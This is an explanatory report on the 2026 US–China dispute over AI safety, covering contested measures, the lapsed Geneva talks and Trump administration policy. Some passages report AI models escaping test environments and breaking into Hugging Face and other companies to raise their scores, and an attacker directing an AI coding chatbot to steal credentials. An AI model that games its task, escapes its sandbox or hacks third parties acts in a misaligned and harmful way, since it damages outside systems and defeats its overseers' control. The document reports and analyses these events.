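# The dispute between the United States and China over AI safety

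## What are the United States and China arguing about?

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their governments disagree about which safety measures those systems need and who should set them, and China suspects that some of the measures the United States favours are meant mainly to hold it back. The disagreement intensified in 2026, after American companies built models with strong hacking ability, but those models also gave the two governments a reason to start talking again.

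Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in the world at the time. A model consists largely of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the model and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Training requires many specialised chips, whose combined computing power is known as compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Chips matter to the dispute because a government can stop a shipment of them at the border, while weights matter because they are stored in a computer file that nobody can recall once thousands of people have copied it.

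Safety measures for these models address two kinds of danger. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example through cyberattacks or weapons. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attack that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker, apparently after money, had taken over an organisation's cloud systems. Using a prompt and a set of instructions, the attacker got an AI coding chatbot to help plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in less than six hours. The AI scanned for weak points and fixed technical problems as they came up. A person still started the campaign, though, and Google's analysts had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

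The other danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would raise their scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard it as the first real-world case of its kind. Some experts dislike that description. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the view of Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, that the system had done what its developers asked and had simply cheated.

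Woodward is probably right that nothing rebelled, but a system that pursues its assigned task by means nobody approved is close to what safety researchers have long worried about. The incident was still mild. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and OpenAI did regain it. The report also judged that current systems lacked the abilities to pose such a risk, but its evidence stopped before December 2025, and that judgement has quickly become dated.

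### The measures in dispute

Six measures come up again and again.

Testing before release is voluntary at the federal level in the United States and compulsory for many products in China. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump had a clause added stating that the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) explains that developers in China must register most new public-facing models with the government and pass a series of tests before release.

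Both companies and governments can limit who may use a model. In spring 2026, the American developer Anthropic postponed the general release of its model Mythos because it feared misuse by criminals, and gave it to a small group of testers instead, according to Techzine's *Google*. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their products in China. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Washington already uses export controls as a de facto licensing system, and that Beijing is moving towards a licensing system of its own. This is a commentator's interpretation, and it does not fit well with the text of the June order.

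Incident reporting means a company tells an authority, or one government tells another, when something has gone seriously wrong. Existing American rules are narrow. California and New York require large developers to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Booth notes that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The two governments had no direct line for such warnings before September 2026, when they agreed to set one up.

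Limits on open-weight release would mainly affect China. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the drawbacks: developers cannot recall such a model, users can strip out its safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what they do with it. Many Chinese companies publish their models this way, while most American frontier models stay closed. On Hugging Face, roughly 70 per cent of derivative models (adaptations of existing models) now build on Chinese originals, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. American policy on open models is also mixed. The month the two presidents met, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States needed more open models to counter China's, as the Associated Press reported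 in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Chip controls are US rules that forbid selling advanced chips or chipmaking equipment abroad, or require a licence to do so. They are the only item here that one country imposes on the other.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve, without stopping development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in an essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. Amodei wanted China to take part. In the same essay, he asked Washington to keep restricting China's supply of chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. Chinese officials and newspapers seized on the combination.

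### Three disagreements that people run together

When the United States and China argue about any of these measures, they may disagree about which risks matter, who should write the rules, or whether the measure is really meant for safety. They can agree on one of these questions and still disagree on the others.

Chan writes that the two countries worry about different risks. Leading American developers are trying to use AI to build better AI, a process they call recursive self-improvement, and some fear that it will soon run too fast for people to control. Chinese companies work on it too, but they have less compute, are progressing more slowly, and think that point is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about faked videos of political leaders, chatbots that give the wrong answer about Taiwan, emotional dependence, harm to children, and unrest that could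 threaten the Communist Party. Chan asks why China would agree to slow down if the crisis is not close.

This contrast is shrinking. Chan himself sees limited signs that Beijing takes large-scale threats more seriously than it did. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst whom The Indian Express interviewed for *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, points to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, in which a national standards committee names recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. The framework is nonbinding, but it suggests that the two countries now disagree less about whether these things could happen than about how soon they could happen and how much priority they deserve.

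Even if the two countries agreed on that as well, somebody would still have to write the rules and check compliance. Amodei proposes placing an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with the same access as an employee to models in training. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, Zhao explains, but that power belongs to the state, and no outside evaluator works inside a Chinese laboratory on a continuing basis. The two governments are just as divided over international rules. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he firmly opposed regulating AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*, while President Xi Jinping has called for a global governance framework and sought developing countries' support for it. A Chinese official could accept every technical claim about escaping models and still refuse to let an American-designed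 body inspect DeepSeek.

The two countries disagree most bitterly about motive. After Amodei's essay, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. A few days earlier, three US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies do this and that the United States wanted a monopoly. The American side is suspicious too. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said on Fox News that Washington could neither trust China to keep a promise about AI nor verify that it had, so a slowdown would "hand the whole ball game to China", according to the Associated Press.

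Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised the problem with the Associated Press that September, in remarks carried by the Los Angeles Times. If Washington wants China to cooperate on the safety of frontier models while restricting China's access to the compute those models need, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Whether the United States and China can cooperate on AI safety despite American chip controls depends on the safety measure. The two governments can warn each other about an AI system that has escaped its developer whatever their trade rules are, since a telephone line needs no advanced chips. Limiting the pace of AI development is much harder, because the trailing side would have to stop catching up while chip controls kept widening the gap. Amodei sees no conflict between safety and advantage. He considers a Chinese lead a grave danger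 in itself, so he regards keeping the American lead as a safety measure. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Studies of how chip controls affect Chinese laboratories will not resolve that disagreement. It would be more useful to know whether Washington would ever relax the controls in exchange for safety measures, and which measures it would accept.

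### Who is involved

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on AI.
- The US Treasury has a part in talks with Beijing. Under the June order it also organises a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws.
- The US Commerce Department administers the chip controls. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.
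- China's foreign ministry speaks for Beijing on AI diplomacy, and its commerce ministry answers American trade measures and accusations of copying.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and handles the registration of public AI services.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, steers industrial policy, including the spread of AI through the economy.
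- Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) are the leading American developers.
- DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) are prominent Chinese developers, all known for open-weight models.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so readers will see the new terms in American documents from late that year. He had complained that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order's full text, adds that the change was meant to improve the technology's poor public image.

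The new name, "Super Intelligence (SI)", covers the same things as "artificial intelligence". Trump's order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to suggest a different one. In technical writing, superintelligence has a much narrower meaning: AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic there, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Business Today reported that the subject would be superintelligence, but Trump meant AI in general. Older documents, including the June order, use the old term.

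China seems to have politely declined the name, although the American account differs. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Mint noted that Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version. China's own list of the summit's results still uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, as the Hong Kong reporter 許 pointed out in *美國使用｢超級智能｣代替｢人工智能｣*.

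### Timeline, July 2025 to September 2026

- July 2025: Trump releases an AI Action Plan that calls for removing regulations that hold back American AI, as recalled in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- April 2026: Anthropic limits its Mythos model to selected testers.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits China, the first US president to do so in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026).
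- 19 May 2026: China's foreign ministry confirms that the two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary government access to frontier models.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing and for continued chip controls, days after US agencies accuse Chinese developers of malicious distillation.
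- 22 September 2026: Trump speaks against AI regulation at the United Nations.
- 24–25 September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington. Their governments announce an AI Dialogue, with its next round due in November, and an incident channel.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

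## How did official talks on AI safety begin, and why did they stop?

The two governments tried to start regular talks on AI before 2026, but they met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. American officials who took part mostly blame the Chinese side, which wanted to discuss chip controls. They are partly right, but there is no sign that Beijing ever called off the talks, and the long break in talks began after a new administration in Washington lost interest.

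### From Woodside to Geneva

On 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at an estate in Woodside, California. They affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI talks beside a working group on illegal drugs as one more area of cooperation, but devotes a full paragraph to Xi's complaint that Washington was using export controls, investment screening and sanctions to contain China. That argument later took over the talks in Geneva.

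Nobody had settled what the talks would cover. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) called the agreement modest. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned that several Chinese agencies were pushing different approaches to AI. The Cyberspace Administration had taken the lead on domestic rules, while the science ministry had led China's delegation to the Bletchley summit in Britain the same month. Sheehan advised Washington to work out what each agency wanted, and to learn how China regulated AI before seeking a binding agreement.

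Preparations took six months. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made progress on planning the talks with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in January 2024, and the Americans then expected them to start in the spring, as Magnier reported in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. In April Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed to go ahead. American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and were not seeking particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also stressed that they would not negotiate over Washington's policies, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. That ruled out a bargain over chip controls, the subject the Chinese side most wanted to discuss.

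### Seven hours in a hotel

The delegations, about nine officials each, talked for seven hours on 14 May 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, led the Americans with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

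Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), led a long presentation on measuring and monitoring AI systems. The Americans also hoped to learn how Chinese officials planned to regulate AI and how they judged its most serious risks. They then raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China), according to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024). Watson did not say what kind of misuse, but officials told Bloomberg that it included uses that could encroach on human rights. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points to China's vast surveillance system, which relies partly on AI.

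Yang's department published China's account on social media, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it. The Chinese delegates said that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and that the United Nations should take the lead in governing it. They also took "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure, including export controls and limits on American investment in Chinese technology. According to the Chinese account, both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and both reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed at Woodside.

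The United States announced new tariffs on Chinese goods that same day, including a quadrupled rate on electric cars. Washington had signalled the tariffs well in advance, and the Chinese came anyway. Jennifer Welch, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics and a former White House China director, inferred from this that Beijing had worries of its own about AI.

### How the Americans remember it

Accounts of the Geneva meeting have become more negative. A week after it, two Biden administration officials told Bloomberg that the conversations had been cordial and had prepared the ground for more. Two years later, four people who had attended said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese delegates had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Center gave a similar account in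 a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said the Chinese delegates were professional and courteous but had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", while the Americans took the assignment seriously.

The harshest account is in an Economist article, *MAD problem* (2026), in which people familiar with the talks said that China's officials had refused to discuss AI safety at all until the United States lifted its chip controls. That is hard to reconcile with the two governments' statements, which agree that the sides exchanged views on AI risks and how to manage them. Such statements are usually polite, but these two were frank enough to include each side's complaints. Most likely the Chinese delegates spoke about safety in general terms, did not take up Kelly's technical material, and moved on to chips. All these recollections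 come from Americans, and Center was by then urging Trump's negotiators to expect little from China.

### No second round

The delegations left Geneva without a date for another meeting. When Sullivan visited Beijing in late August 2024, the two sides agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), but this wording did not commit them to a date. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan confirmed that the two sides were working towards another round. He also said that he had defended the technology restrictions at length and that the two sides had not agreed about them.

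The American election was then about ten weeks away. After it, Biden and Xi met once more, in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance in a process that had otherwise produced modest results.

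Trump took office in January 2025. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to pick up the dialogue, but that its approach was "far more laissez-faire" and it did not seem very interested. Some people had expected the new White House to revive the talks, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Instead, the two governments' discussions of AI over the next year were mostly about chips and computing power.

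The new US administration's lack of interest explains the end of the talks better than the tariff conflict of 2025 does, though the conflict cannot have helped. That spring each government raised its tariffs on most of the other's goods above 100 per cent, and trade dominated their diplomacy for the rest of the year. But earlier tariffs had not kept Chinese officials away from the Geneva talks. Trump and Xi even agreed to "work together" on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, yet the year ended without a meeting of officials on AI.

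### Beijing's habit of cutting channels

Beijing has often suspended talks with the United States over unrelated disputes, which gives American diplomats another reason to doubt that talks with China will last. The best-known case followed a visit to Taiwan in August 2022 by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and on 5 August its foreign ministry cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) listed in full. Most took more than a year to recover.

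| Contact stopped in August 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Talks between regional military commanders | The presidents agreed at Woodside to restart them by telephone; in August 2024 Sullivan was still announcing a future call |
| Defence policy talks | The presidents agreed at Woodside to resume them |
| Meetings on military safety at sea | The presidents agreed at Woodside to resume them |
| Work against illegal drugs | Resumed at Woodside, with a new working group |
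| Climate talks | Envoys were talking again before Woodside |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Both sides agreed in August 2024 to continue it |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases, and work against cross-border crime | Both sides agreed in August 2024 to continue cooperation on law enforcement |

Isaac Kardon, who studied the Chinese military at Carnegie, wrote with Huang and Sheehan that Beijing routinely withholds military contacts to show displeasure and later offers to resume them as if that were a concession. The Woodside summit, which produced the AI talks, fits this pattern well because it also restored military channels that China had cut fifteen months earlier.

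Two months after Geneva, on 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry similarly postponed a new round of nuclear arms control consultations and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, as Liang (2024) reported in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. Kulacki (2024) noted in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* that earlier discussions between the two countries' arms control experts had been disappointing, which could also have discouraged Beijing.

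The AI talks ended differently from the nuclear consultations, which Beijing put off six weeks before agreeing in principle to a second round on AI. Still, Beijing's habit of cutting off official talks shows that a dispute over Taiwan could easily interrupt a future AI dialogue. Chinese observers, for their part, complain that Congress or a new president may undo whatever an American administration promises, according to Geopolitechs. The fate of the Geneva talks after January 2025 is a fair example.

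### Were the wrong people in the room?

Many of the Americans were dissatisfied with the Chinese delegation. Some complained privately that it consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussion never seriously addressed the risks of frontier models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, similarly contrasts American technical experts with Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that this mismatch let the meeting drift into politics and trade. They also say the Geneva meeting was about military AI, but neither government's statement supports this.

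The attendance list complicates the complaint. Watson and the Chinese foreign ministry both record that China sent regulators from the Cyberspace Administration. The science ministry, the industry ministry and the economic planning agency also sent people. Chhabra and Center were themselves policy officials, although they had brought Kelly. Nobody outside the room can tell whether the Chinese regulators knew how to test a model, or whether Yang let them speak. Six Chinese bodies shared about nine seats, so most can have sent only one or two people.

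Yang's role probably matters more than the others on the list. Sheehan told Bloomberg that China seemed to treat the dialogue as "one piece of managing the bilateral relationship", while for the United States it was part of managing AI risks worldwide. If so, Beijing picked a diplomat to lead because it wanted a diplomatic meeting. Engineers would have improved the conversation, but Beijing would have given them the same instructions.

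### Was any risk worth a concession?

The other explanation is that neither government yet saw a danger serious enough to justify concessions. China would have had to set aside its grievance over chips or accept limits proposed by the country that was ahead. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials found talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract". They did not share the American preoccupation with artificial general intelligence (usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and were more interested in using AI in industry. They also tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

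Some evidence suggests that China was not indifferent. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was ever uninterested in general intelligence or unaware of its risks. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that friends in the Biden administration had led him to expect little concern in China about technological catastrophe. When he visited research institutes and companies there, people raised AI safety unprompted. But researchers' concern does not necessarily reach the officials who write a delegation's instructions. Center, who is not optimistic about Beijing, said in September 2026 that more Chinese researchers now took the risks seriously and that China's leaders spoke about them a little more openly than before.

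The Americans were not offering much either. They took the risks seriously enough to bring the head of their safety institute, but had ruled out any change to their policies before they arrived. According to Singer, Washington rejected "chips for safety", in which it would ease chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, and he thinks it was right to. Perhaps it was, but the refusal left the Chinese delegates with little to gain from a detailed discussion of a danger they considered remote.

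Unwillingness to make concessions explains more of the history of the talks than the choice of delegates does. It accounts for both the stalemate in Geneva and the lack of talks in 2025, when the US government was the reluctant one. It also fits the one success, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which required almost no concessions from either country. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each country already had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of those weapons, and that neither made its policy depend on the other's.

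## What does the US government want?

The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and it treats that lead as the country's main protection against dangerous AI. It will work with Beijing on threats to both countries, such as criminals who get hold of a powerful model, but it rejects international regulation and anything that would force American companies to slow down. In November 2026 Trump became more open to safety rules at home, though not to global ones.

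### Why the lead counts as a safety measure

Officials have given their reasoning piecemeal, in documents, speeches and interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The country that leads in AI will set the terms for everyone else.
2. A Chinese lead would put the United States in grave danger.
3. China would not slow down if the United States did, whatever it promised.
4. The United States therefore protects itself mainly by staying ahead, and should cooperate with China only on threats that both countries face.

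*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the White House's main statement of AI policy. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, so America must win this race as it won the space race. The White House proposed loosening the rules on developers, speeding up permits for data centres, selling American chips and models to allies, and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. It also told American diplomats to counter "authoritarian influence" in the international bodies that discuss AI.

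A country with the most capable models may still not set the standards everywhere. The White House itself expected that open-weight models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and Chinese developers are already strong in such models.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has made the most dramatic warnings about a Chinese lead. In June 2026 he called it America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that the large American defence budget would not then protect the country. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

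In a second speech that day, in Dallas, Bessent said China could never overtake the United States because its companies only copy American models, and a pupil who copies homework never gets the higher mark. That claim is in tension with his first speech. El Financiero's *EU advierte que 'no habrá pasado mañana' si China toma delantera* (2026) reports both. In April he had put the American lead at just three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. Chinese companies could stay three months behind for years by copying well. But if they can only copy, China cannot pull away, and a slower American industry would leave them with less to copy.

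Bessent argued against a pause, saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. NPR's White House correspondent, Emily Feng, said in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* that Trump and his advisers fear China would promise restraint, break its word and use the time to overtake the United States (Kelly and Feng, 2026). Feng noted that people dispute whether China could build the most powerful models first, and she questioned whether it would want to build one that could turn on everyone, including China.

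### What Washington will discuss with Beijing

The same reasoning shapes the administration's idea of cooperation. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC (2026) that the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead". He doubted there would be talks if China were ahead. He said the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. He also planned to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the protocol and then roll them out to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

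So Bessent saw the talks as another way for the country leading in AI to set the terms. That helps explain why Chinese officials are wary of them. He was asking China to negotiate from second place, though he did not expect there would be negotiations if China were ahead.

The agenda grew over the following months. In September Bessent said Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" and that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 10 November he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He warned in the same speech that the two countries' interests would "not always coincide". Nothing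 he listed would require an American company to slow its AI development.

### The safety work in the Action Plan

The administration also addresses technical risks in the Action Plan, which acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The plan asks the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds ambitious military research, to start a programme on interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their outputs) and on controlling AI systems. It also asks CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and nuclear weapons.

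Competition is a major reason the US government studies and tests AI models. Unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, so the military would benefit from understanding them. Testing American models also gives the government a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have, because American models are ahead.

Most of these measures fund research or rely on developers' cooperation. The plan is stricter about biology. It would require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the White House wanted the government to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan proposes no such requirement for the companies that build frontier models. Presumably the White House thought a burden on biology laboratories was unlikely to threaten America's lead in AI.

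### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

In September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing, Trump dismissed almost every proposal for new safety rules. He phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's appearance on stage at a Los Angeles conference, and told the audience that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 14 September he wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

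Trump also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) mentions two possible examples: the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and one of the company's more advanced models had been temporarily banned. The administration is evidently willing to intervene against a single company, but Trump opposed a general rule that would bind every developer and outlast his presidency.

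On 24 September, just before his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Within two days the White House had announced the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) presented this as a sign that Trump's public position and his government's private diplomacy did not fully match. They did differ, but less than it appears, because neither the talks nor the channel restricts what companies can develop.

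Trump's tone changed in November, days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and he said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. But he did not want regulations that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, and it was unclear how far he would go, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

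Domestic politics probably explains the change better than anything China did. AI had become a political liability for Trump before the election, partly because voters disliked new data centres and feared for their jobs. Large majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents wanted more regulation, according to polling cited in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

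Trump continued to oppose international rules on AI. At the United Nations in September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. On 19 November, he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it. He conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026).

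Trump also said in the *60 Minutes* interview that "China has no guardrails". That is wrong, because China requires most new public models to be registered and tested.

### Disagreements at home

Trump prefers light regulation of AI, but The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that some administration officials have pushed for stronger safety measures, while others warn that regulation would stifle innovation. The article calls the June order on frontier models "largely toothless".

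Trump has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 processors to China under licence. This conflicts with the idea that America's lead keeps it safe, because the chips could help China catch up. Feng called this "a big tension" and attributed it to Trump's wish to sell more American chips abroad. By August 2026, officials who had initially promoted chip exports were warning about Chinese progress and considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*.

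The Treasury and the Commerce Department have separate roles in China policy, although there is little public evidence of a quarrel between them. When CNBC asked Bessent in May about approvals for H200 sales, he said he knew nothing about them and that such decisions belonged to Commerce, according to The Daily Signal. Bessent leads the talks with China but does not run the policy on chip exports, even though looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit.

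Members of Congress disagree more openly. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. In September, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he believed China would overtake the United States, and said he would like technology companies to take the lead on making AI safer. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and wrote in November that this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA.

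States have passed their own AI laws, such as the disclosure rules in California and New York. In the Action Plan, the White House wanted to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones. Trump went further in November 2025 by demanding a single federal standard in place of 50 sets of state rules. He warned that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reports. But a federal standard could also be strict. Amodei wants federal regulation because it would cover companies that refuse to slow down voluntarily, so supporters of a single standard may want opposite things from it.

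### What if the American systems fail?

Even a secure lead over China would not protect Americans from American companies' AI systems. By September 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped secure test environments and hacked other companies, according to The Straits Times. These incidents were unrelated to China's position in the race. A leading country also encounters new dangers first, which is why the White House expected American models to give a preview of them.

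A lead over China also does not stop hostile actors from using American models. Anthropic disclosed in September that foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyber operations, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. A scholar of international relations and technology cites these cases in Business Standard and concludes that an unregulated American industry threatens the United States more than a surge in Chinese capabilities would. That comparison is hard to prove, because the incidents so far have been fairly mild and China has not taken the lead. Even if it is wrong, the United States can face both dangers, and staying ahead would address only the one from Chinese capabilities.

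Trump says the danger is exaggerated and that existing law can deal with whatever danger remains. However, prosecutors usually act after harm has occurred, which would be of little help if a model caused irreversible harm.

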